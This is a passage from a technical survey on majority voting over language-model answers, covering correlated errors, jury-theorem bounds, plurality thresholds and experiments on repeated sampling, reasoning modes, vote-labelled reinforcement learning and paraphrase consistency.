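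The normal approximation has the same weakness as the effective number. It treats the share of wrong votes as a bell curve with mean ε and variance ε(1 − ε)/N_eff, and takes the area beyond one half as the chance of a wrong majority. This predicts limiting errors of 11% and 9% for the two models whose true limits are 39% and 0. In a large vote, the share of wrong votes is nearly p(x), so the approximation works only if the distribution of p(x) over the questions is roughly bell-shaped. Bertalanič and Fortuna found the approximation close for multiple-choice questions, but up to about 7 percentage points off for teams that mixed different models. This may not be a demanding test, because many of the correlations they measured were around 0.9, where ε and ρ largely determine the result.

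Some papers place the bell curve one step further back. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that a model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and that the scores of different models are correlated. Majority voting then has an error floor of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, not between the errors. For ε = 20% and ρ = 0.3 the floor is about 6%. That figure depends on the assumed shape as well as on the correlation.

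A user who wants a guarantee without assuming a shape for the distribution of p(x) can apply Markov's inequality to p(x)² instead of p(x). *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) uses this step to bound the error of a vote by four times the chance that two randomly drawn voters are both wrong. If two queries are both wrong on 1% of questions, a very large vote is wrong on at most 4%. With ε = 20% and ρ = 0.3, the bound is 35.2%, just above Liu's exact worst case of 34.8%. Because the bound is also a worst case, finding out how voting will actually perform requires asking each question enough times to tell whether p(x) is above or below one half.

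### Juries with dependent votes

Political scientists extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes long before language models existed. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), Ladha proved that a majority can still do better than a single voter if the average correlation between votes stays below a bound. Karge describes several later results of this type, including one by Pivato that limits the average covariance instead. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so high correlation doesn't guarantee a bad result.

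Lower correlation between errors does not always make a vote more accurate. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) concludes that it does, because its upper bound on the vote's error falls as ρ falls, but the error itself can rise while the bound falls. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a counterexample with three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.52, and the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent advisers of the same accuracy. The correlated advisers do better because all three are wrong whenever the majority is wrong, so no correct vote is outvoted.

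There is similar evidence from combinations of ordinary machine-learning classifiers. According to *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Kuncheva and Whitaker compared many measures of disagreement between classifiers in 2003 and found that their relationship to the combination's accuracy was weak and inconsistent on real problems.

Knowing the source of the correlation allows firmer predictions. In a model that goes back to Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), every voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges independently. Karge shows that if the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two votes is π². This is the probability that both voters copy the leader, and the leader links their votes only when both do.

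Suppose the leader is wrong 20% of the time, and so is each voter who doesn't copy the leader. If voters copy 55% of the time, the correlation ρ between votes is 0.30. When the leader is wrong, each vote is wrong with probability 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64, so with many voters the majority repeats the leader's error, and the error rate approaches 20% as voters are added. If voters copy only 30% of the time, that probability falls to 0.44, so a large enough vote is usually right even when the leader is wrong, and the error rate approaches zero. The limit switches from zero to 20% when the copying probability π passes 0.375, where ρ is about 0.14.

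Karge's general guarantee gives the same threshold here, and he restates it as a limit on ρ. That limit holds only for correlation that arises in this way. The model with p(x) = 0.45 on its hard questions has a ρ of 0.31, well above the limit, yet a large vote removes all its errors. A ρ of 0.1 is below the limit, but Liu's range for it still allows a limiting error of up to 15%. For a language model, a widespread mistake in the training text might have the same effect as the opinion leader, although nobody could know π in advance.

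Correlation also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the answer is right. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the researchers linked the advisers through hidden normal scores with a correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 questions. With a correlation of 0.5, this happened about once in 66 questions. A user who sees only the votes can't tell these cases from a unanimous right answer.

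### More than two possible answers

A growing plurality vote succeeds if the right answer is more frequent than every single wrong one. Its limit therefore depends on how the wrong answers divide among themselves, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes in its formula for the limiting accuracy. Let c be the share of a question's wrong answers that go to the most common wrong answer. The right answer has frequency 1 − p(x) and its strongest rival c·p(x), so the vote succeeds in the limit if

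$$p(x) \;<\; \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If all wrong answers are the same, c is 1 and the threshold is one half, as with two options. If the wrong answers divide evenly among ten alternatives, c is 0.1, and the vote can succeed with an error rate as high as 90%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, c is at least one third, so voting can't fix an error rate above 75%.

The bound of 2ε still holds for a plurality vote, because an answer with more than half of the votes also has the most votes. Liu points out that guarantees of success for a strict majority carry over to a plurality vote, but upper limits on a strict majority's accuracy do not. ρ reflects whether two answers are both wrong, but not whether they are the *same* wrong answer, which requires a separate measure such as a collision index, c. For example, a model that gets each question wrong 70% of the time has a ρ of 0, but a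 large plurality vote gets every question right if c = 0.1 and every question wrong if c = 0.6.

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that if the right answer has frequency p₁ and a wrong one has a higher frequency p₂, the chance that the right answer wins a vote of N samples is at most exp(−N(√p₂ − √p₁)²). For frequencies of 30% and 40%, the right answer could still win up to 49% of votes with 100 samples, but it would win fewer than one in a thousand with 1,000 samples.

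Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* that when a model gives one wrong answer to a question more often than the right one, the accuracy of the vote tends to zero as the number of samples grows. They tested voting on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by having Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each up to 30 times and taking the most frequent answer. On two problems, accuracy rose with more samples and then levelled off. On problem 3, the model answered 2 more often than the correct answer, 4, and accuracy kept falling as the number of samples grew. This lowered the average over all three problems once the vote exceeded 15 samples. The experiment covered only three problems, with five trials of each, so it can't show how common such questions are.

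## Experiments that sample the same question many times

Researchers measure how often a wrong answer wins the vote by sending a model the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Only the random sampling varies, so the share of wrong answers estimates p(x) for that wording. These experiments can't show whether a different wording would remove the error.

### Where voting removes errors

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The model solved 56.5% of the problems at temperature zero. The most frequent of 40 sampled answers was right on 74.4%, so voting removed about two fifths of the errors.

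The gain depended on the kind of question. PaLM-540B started at 79.0% on both SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Voting raised the SVAMP score to 86.6% but the CommonsenseQA score to only 80.7%. A slip in arithmetic can lead to almost any number, so wrong answers rarely match. A model that lacks a piece of everyday knowledge has only a few options to choose from, and may prefer the same wrong one each time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the short list of options and how much from the type of error.

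Voting did not improve accuracy on tasks the model could not do at all. UL2-20B, a much smaller model, never correctly joined the last letters of four words, with or without voting. When asked whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips, it was right half the time in both cases, which is no better than guessing.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors on which all samples agree. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If all 16 had the same meaning and the answer was wrong, they called it a *self-consistent error*. If at least one sample differed, they called the error inconsistent.

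Requiring all 15 samples to agree is a strict test. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, all 15 samples will agree only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The error will then count as inconsistent more than half the time, although a majority vote would almost certainly pick the wrong answer. Self-consistent errors are therefore only some of the errors that voting can't remove.

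Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. On the science questions in SciQ and the trivia questions in TriviaQA, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Voting therefore cannot correct as large a share of the errors that remain in larger models. The researchers suggest common misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause of the self-consistent errors, but did not test this.

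Methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement among answers also fail on self-consistent errors. One such method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. A wide spread suggests an error. The usual score for such a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

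That fall follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have no spread to measure. A more informative result comes from a small classifier that doesn't compare samples but uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Its AUROC also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations as it processed the same answer raised that score to 0.87.

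### How often the leading answer is wrong

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares the accuracy of a single sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each question of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The samples came from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

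Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote reduces the chance of a right answer to nearly zero. If the right answer leads with 45%, a vote can raise its chance to nearly 100%. In Bahuguna's data, the worst loss was 47 percentage points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70. On many of the questions that voting "harmed", a single query would usually have been wrong anyway. Llama's result is less surprising than Qwen's because Llama's accuracy on single samples was barely above the 25% that guessing would give.

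Strong agreement among samples was a sign of correctness for Qwen but not for Llama, so a user cannot always rely on it to predict which questions voting will harm. Qwen's leading answer was right on 52.5% of the questions where it had at least three quarters of the samples, compared with 33.9% where it had less than half. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%. Only 35 questions fell into Llama's high-agreement group, too few to show that agreement made an error more likely.

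Bahuguna also tried a rule that returned the leading answer among eight samples if at least six agreed, and otherwise used the full vote of 64. For Qwen, this rule was right on 36.8% of questions, while always using the full vote was right on 36.9%. The rule could hardly have prevented much harm, because it returns a leading answer either way, and the leading answer is usually wrong on the harmed questions.

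Agreement was also a weak guide to correctness in a larger study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, drawing 50 samples for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

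The full-size gpt-4.1 gave the most consistent answers. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the shared answer was wrong in 28% of such cases. Ding also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, drawing ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of the ten samples agreed, and their shared answer was wrong on 36% of those questions.

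Many of these errors recurred across participants. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1's samples strongly agreed on a wrong answer for every participant who tested the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts. However, an average of only 2.5 people tested each question, and some answers may have been counted as wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same data, stopping once the samples agreed used 60% fewer samples and left the error rate unchanged.

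### Errors that come from the position of information

Repeated samples of a multiple-choice prompt all list the options in the same order. If a model tends to avoid option D, that tendency affects every sample and therefore the vote. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two random orders. Both gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there. The same answer won the vote in all three orders on 56% of the questions for gpt-4.1 and only 35% for gpt-4.1-mini.

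Shuffling the options also lowered the accuracy of the vote, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1, though the margins of error overlap because there were so few questions. A bias against D doesn't obviously explain the drop, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling. The models' familiarity with the published order of the options might explain it, but the experiment did not test for that.

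Position can matter even more in long prompts. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, Byerly and Khashabi tested eight models on tasks such as summarising reports and answering questions about long articles. Choosing an answer from eight samples significantly improved on the answer at temperature zero in only three of 56 combinations of model and task.

In most of those comparisons, the tasks had free-form answers, and GPT-4o picked the sample it judged best out of eight instead of taking a vote. GPT-4o's choices and the samples' higher temperature both affected the results. The researchers took a true plurality vote only on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and no model improved on it. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69.7% to 63.7%, but the other seven models lost at most one point.

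To isolate the effect of position, Byerly and Khashabi placed one document containing the answer among up to 29 others and moved it around. When they asked the models which document held the answer, accuracy fell steadily as that document moved towards the end. With 30 documents and the right one last, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases. Independent samples that were each right 6% of the time would produce the same figure, so it doesn't prove on its own that the errors were correlated. The stronger evidence is that moving the document changed accuracy so much while the question and answer stayed the same. A poor position makes an error more likely in every sample, including any extra ones drawn.

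### What reasoning does to the spread of wrong answers

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studied how this reasoning affects errors using Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning mode the user can switch on and off. The weights are the same in both settings, which avoids the differences in size and training that would confound a comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. With the mode off, the models still write some working, but they use less than a quarter as many tokens.

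The study covered eight models: two sizes of Qwen3 (8 billion and 32 billion weights), each counted once with reasoning on and once with it off, and four models from other families. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. The problems came from three sets of mathematics questions with open answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten).

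Althoubi measured how often wrong answers to a problem coincide. If *n* samples for a problem x are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the *collision index* is

$$C(x) = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

One index of agreement among wrong answers is the chance that two wrong samples, drawn at random, give the same answer. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in two of eight samples. Of the six wrong answers, three are 12, two are 15 and one is 20. The index is then (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0) / (6 × 5), or 0.27, and 12 wins the vote with three samples to the right answer's two. If the six wrong answers were all different, the index would be 0 and the right answer would win. The share of wrong answers that go to the most common one, *c*, is 0.5 in this example. The index depends on all the wrong answers, but only *c* appears in the condition for a plurality vote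 to succeed.

Turning on reasoning raised the average collision index in all ten comparisons. The table also shows the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, which Althoubi calls the "danger zone".

| Problem set | Qwen3 size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Danger zone, reasoning off | Danger zone, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
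| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
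| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

If the reasoning mode had no effect, ten rises in ten comparisons would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they involve only two sets of weights. In four of the ten, the margin of error includes zero. The consistent direction is better evidence than any single comparison.

The index covers only problems with at least two wrong samples. A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, so its average comes from a smaller and probably harder set of problems, which might explain its higher index. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. It also rose on mathematics problems, which have no options, so a preference for certain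 option letters cannot fully explain the increase.

### Why the overall effect on voting is small

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of one removed 25.0% of errors for the four models with reasoning on and 24.9% for the four without. More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but these shares are nearly equal. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 without, but Althoubi rejects this comparison because the reasoning models were already right about 96% of the time and had little left to gain.

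He attributes this to two opposing effects of reasoning. How the wrong answers are spread matters mainly in the danger zone, since a right answer with more than half of the samples wins regardless. Reasoning makes wrong answers in the zone more likely to coincide, which should make a vote there more likely to fail. But it also shrinks the zone, from 36.9% of problems to 13.6% on average across the ten comparisons, so there are fewer problems on which concentrated errors can do harm.

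The two effects did not cancel everywhere. On the other four problem sets combined, voting removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' remaining errors, compared with 9.1% without reasoning. The danger zone includes problems on which all eight samples were wrong, so it is larger than the set of problems that voting can decide.

A more direct test includes only problems where one to three of the eight samples were right. On these problems, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but reasoning models had too few such problems to rule out chance.

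Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors also explain why agreement in Bahuguna's study was a poor guide to which answers were right. This can only be part of the explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models had a reasoning mode.

### Choosing an answer other than the most frequent one

When a wrong answer wins the vote, the right one may still be among the samples. Giving more weight to samples to which the model assigned a higher probability might help find it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability PaLM-540B had assigned to it, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote.

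Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five problem sets, 280 combinations in all. None was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, too small an edge on too few problems to matter. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, one confidence signal, a high probability on the final answer, was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off but of an error with reasoning on.

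Bahuguna's measurements suggest why confidence in the final answer helps so little. When a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the leading answer, the model typically still gave its chosen letter odds of about 780 million to one over the next-best letter. The chain of reasoning had apparently already settled the answer, right or wrong. Right answers came with slightly more confidence than wrong ones across different questions, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which are the samples a weighted vote compares.

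In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) examined how much a better way of choosing among samples could improve on majority voting. They gave 150 competition mathematics problems to three open reasoning models and took votes over 16 samples. The leading answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the samples in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so in the other cases no method of choosing among the samples could have succeeded.

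They then collected eight more answers to each problem and replaced the original result if enough of the new answers agreed on a different one. When the new answers came from the same model reasoning in the same way, this rarely changed anything. Requiring seven or eight matching answers produced no changes. This is what one would expect if the first 16 samples had already shown which answer the model favours.

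Asking the model to write programs that compute the answer, and then running them, worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, the method corrected 2.6 wrong results per 100 cases and made no correct results wrong. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.8 and made 0.7 correct results wrong. A program can avoid calculation errors that recur in written reasoning, but it can still solve the wrong problem if the model misreads the question.

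Answers from a more accurate model corrected up to nine results per 100. But Ma and Zhang found that combining these answers with the weaker model's 16 votes was not clearly better than using the more accurate model alone, even when that model had only eight samples.

### Votes as training labels

Since 2025, researchers have also used votes to train models on questions without known answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning* in *TTRL*. The model produces 64 answers to each question, and the most frequent one becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with new votes from the updated model.

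Training on the 2024 AIME mathematics questions, without their answers, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on single samples from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model, trained separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

For a single question, this training has much the same effect as adding votes, because it favours the most common answer. If nothing learned on one question carried over to others, the trained model could at best match the original model's vote. But Zuo and colleagues found that single samples from the trained model beat a 64-sample vote of the original. Training on one problem set also improved results on others, so the model was learning something general from the questions it had labelled correctly. Some of the improvement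 may have come from changes in the form of the answers, since the smaller model's answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620.

On AIME, the first majority votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right label for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose that among 100 answers, one wrong answer appears 16 times, the right answer appears 10 times, and the other 74 are wrong in various ways. The most common answer becomes the label, and only answers that match it are rewarded. The label is wrong, but the 74 answers don't match it and correctly receive no reward. Only 26 rewards are incorrect, for the 16 wrong answers that match the label and the 10 right answers that don't.

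In this example, only a wrong answer earns a reward, so training on the question favours that answer even though 74% of the rewards are correct. The 92% share of correct rewards therefore can't by itself explain why the model improved. The useful signal has to come from questions where the right answer gets the most votes.

When a wrong answer gets the most votes, training can entrench it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more frequent, and wins the next vote by a larger margin. The paper also reports that the share of questions where a wrong answer leads rises sharply with difficulty.

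Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, the models could solve 44.5% of the problems before training, learned to solve another 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%. The share of problems they got worse on depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

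This damage did not show in average accuracy. Llama's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. The problems that got worse can't all have dropped to zero, since the remaining 46.2% of problems could not have produced a score of 52.1% on their own. But once a wrong answer started winning the vote on a problem, the right answer rarely regained the lead. Among the problems that Llama ended up doing worse on or never solved, the right answer won the vote in about 58% of the early training steps and in almost none by the final third.

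Lin and colleagues track how often the leading answer to a problem changes, as a warning sign. Frequent changes mean several answers are still competing, and the changes stop once one takes over. Their method reduces rewards while the lead is changing, gives small rewards to answers that come a strong second, and often skips problems where one answer has come to dominate after competing with others. For Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

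A stable lead in the vote doesn't show whether the winning answer is right. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of wrong label. Some result from an unlucky draw of samples, and a larger vote makes these rarer. Others occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. They conclude that a training program generally can't detect this second kind without outside information, such as a known answer or a reliable check. Their own training method addresses only the first kind.

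## Experiments that measure whether errors survive rewording

Researchers ask a model the same question in many wordings and compare the answers to find out whether a wrong answer comes from the wording or from something false that the model has learned. Repeated samples of one prompt can't show this.

Researchers often summarise the result as *consistency*, the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If a question has only one right answer and consistency is low, some of the answers must be wrong, and a vote might remove those errors. High consistency is harder to interpret, because the model may be consistently right or wrong.

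*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) includes an extreme case of consistent error. The paper uses 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, "originally aired on" and "premiered on" are two ways to word which network first showed a television series. One baseline ignores the name of the series and always fills in the most common network. It was 100% consistent and 23% accurate, while BERT-large, an early language model, was 61% consistent and 48% accurate.

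Rewording questions can change a model's answers without changing its average accuracy, if about as many answers become correct as become wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found changes in both directions for two models with 7 billion weights, but more answers became wrong than became correct, and accuracy on science questions fell by 6 to 10 percentage points.

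### How much depends on the wording

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, worked out how accuracy and consistency fit together. They define *paraphrastic consistency*, P_C, as the probability that a model's answers to two rewordings of a problem are both right or both wrong. In terms of the per-question error rate p(x), this is

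$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p(x))^2\right] = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[p(x)(1-p(x))\right].$$

They then split the total variance in correctness into a part that comes from the wording and a part that comes from the problem:

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p(x)(1-p(x))\right]}_{\text{wording}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p(x))}_{\text{problem}} .$$

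The problem's share of the total is the error correlation ρ. Anyone who knows a model's accuracy and its paraphrastic consistency can therefore calculate ρ:

$$\rho \;=\; 1 - \frac{1-P_C}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

For a model with 80% accuracy, consistency (P_C) rises from a minimum of 0.68 when ρ is 0 to 1 when ρ is 1.

To measure P_C, the researchers took 1,000 reasoning problems with two possible answers each. In one type, the model reads that a woman is throwing a bowling ball and that she is getting a strike, then decides whether a further sentence, such as one about the ball landing in the gutter, makes the strike more or less likely. Online workers reworded the part of each problem that decides the answer. The researchers checked every rewording and kept 7,782, about eight per problem.

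RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on these tasks, was right on 78% to 88% of the rewordings, depending on the problem set, and was 86% to 92% consistent. These figures imply a ρ of about 0.55 to 0.63, so somewhat more than half of the variance came from the problems and the rest from the wording. GPT-3 Curie, an early and fairly small model, was 79% to 91% consistent, but its accuracy was only 51% to 53%, about chance. It was mostly repeating its guesses, right or wrong, from one wording to the next.

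Models pretrained on more text were more consistent, though the gains slowed after about 100 million tokens. Training on more examples of the task itself lowered consistency. Models trained on few examples gave every problem the same answer, which made them highly consistent but about 50% accurate.

These figures come from old models and a loose definition of rewording. The researchers accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a version of "The man got a discount" because the change doesn't affect the answer. Some of the variance they attribute to wording may therefore come from small changes in content. On three of the four problem sets, RoBERTa was more consistent when the rewordings were written by software, which stayed closer to the original sentences. Studies that use machine-written rewordings may thus overstate how persistent errors are across the ways people phrase a question.

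### Errors that some rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, started with questions that a model got wrong in their original wording and looked for any variation of the prompt that would produce the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions with short answers that are easy to check. The models had to answer without looking anything up.

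The researchers combined 30 rewordings of each question with three instructions that asked for a short answer and with five decoding settings, which varied the temperature and a related control on randomness. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if at least one combination produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every combination produced a confident wrong answer. They put a question in a separate category if the model never answered it correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

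For 62% of the errors, at least one rewording led to the correct answer. For another 36%, the model's answers were confident and wrong every time, and the remaining 2% were classed as uncertain. On average, the rewordings added almost no information about the answer, whether or not any of them corrected the error, so they didn't work by giving the answer away.

One right answer is enough to put a question in the 62%, so that figure does not show that a vote would correct most errors. For the median question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 rewordings correctly (about five) and Llama 13% (about four), so p(x) was 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Llama.

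Suppose a user draws eleven rewordings at random for a question with p(x) = 0.83. The chance that at least one gets the right answer is 87%, but the chance that a majority do is only about 0.5%. The user would need some method other than majority voting to identify the right answer among the eleven.

The medians also imply that a large majority vote could correct at most about 31% of all errors. Half of the questions in the 62% group were at or below the median, so their answers were wrong in most wordings, and no variation corrected the errors outside that group. The true figure is probably well below 31%, since a question has to be far above the median before most of its rewordings produce the right answer.

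A plurality vote could do better if the wrong answers differ from one another. At Gemma's median, the right answer wins a large plurality vote only if no single wrong answer makes up more than about 20% of all wrong answers. At Llama's median, the limit is 15%.

Kim and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers matched. Llama's answers had exactly the same text across decoding settings only 34% of the time, but differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Elazar and colleagues' older study of fill-in-the-blank sentences measured matches more directly. When BERT-large got a fact wrong in every wording, two wordings produced the same wrong answer 48% of the time. The most common wrong answer must then have appeared in at least 48% of the wordings on average, which would easily beat a right answer at 17%. However, BERT had to choose from a fixed list of candidates, which makes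 matches more likely than in free-form answers.

The number of errors counted as uncorrectable depends on how many rewordings the researchers try. Another rewording can produce a right answer and remove a question from the never-corrected group, but it can't add one, so 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that no rewording would correct. The main text gives the 36% and 62% figures for ten rewordings, while an appendix describes labels based on 30. The two sets of labels agreed closely. The researchers also selected the questions for the study, so the errors an ordinary user encounters may divide differently.

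### What happens when the model may say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues repeated the classification with a fourth instruction, which invited the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of errors that were confident and wrong in every variation fell from 36% to 4%. The uncertain category grew from 2% to 32%, and the share that some variation corrected was almost unchanged at 64%.

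The models hadn't become more cautious in general. A question counts as uncertain if the model admits uncertainty even once, and three of the four instructions still asked only for an answer. A vote over all the variations could therefore return the same confident error as before. The result does suggest that users can find many persistent errors by explicitly giving the model the option not to answer. Rewording alone would reveal far fewer.

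The 4% that remained were also hard to detect by other means. Seven published detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in the answers or in the model's internal activations missed, on average, half of these errors, compared with 36% of the errors that some variation could correct. Related methods that try to repair answers fixed about 30% of the correctable errors but only 2% of the persistent ones. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. None of the methods had access to the rewordings, so the way the groups were defined doesn't by itself explain the difference.

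### Common misconceptions

Popular misconceptions seem likely to survive rewording, because the training text repeats them in many forms. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) define an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that the model's training text makes likely. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers, on topics that include health, law and conspiracy theories. Larger models generally gave more false answers than smaller ones, as one would expect if the models were learning the misconceptions from their training text.

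The researchers' method of choosing questions left open another explanation for the errors. They tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right. This produced 437 questions, and they used what they learned to write the other 380. The procedure could also have favoured questions whose unusual phrasing confused the model, and rewording should remove such errors.

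Keeping the phrasing but removing the misconception is one way to separate the explanations. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so sentence structure alone can't explain why the larger models did worse on the original set.

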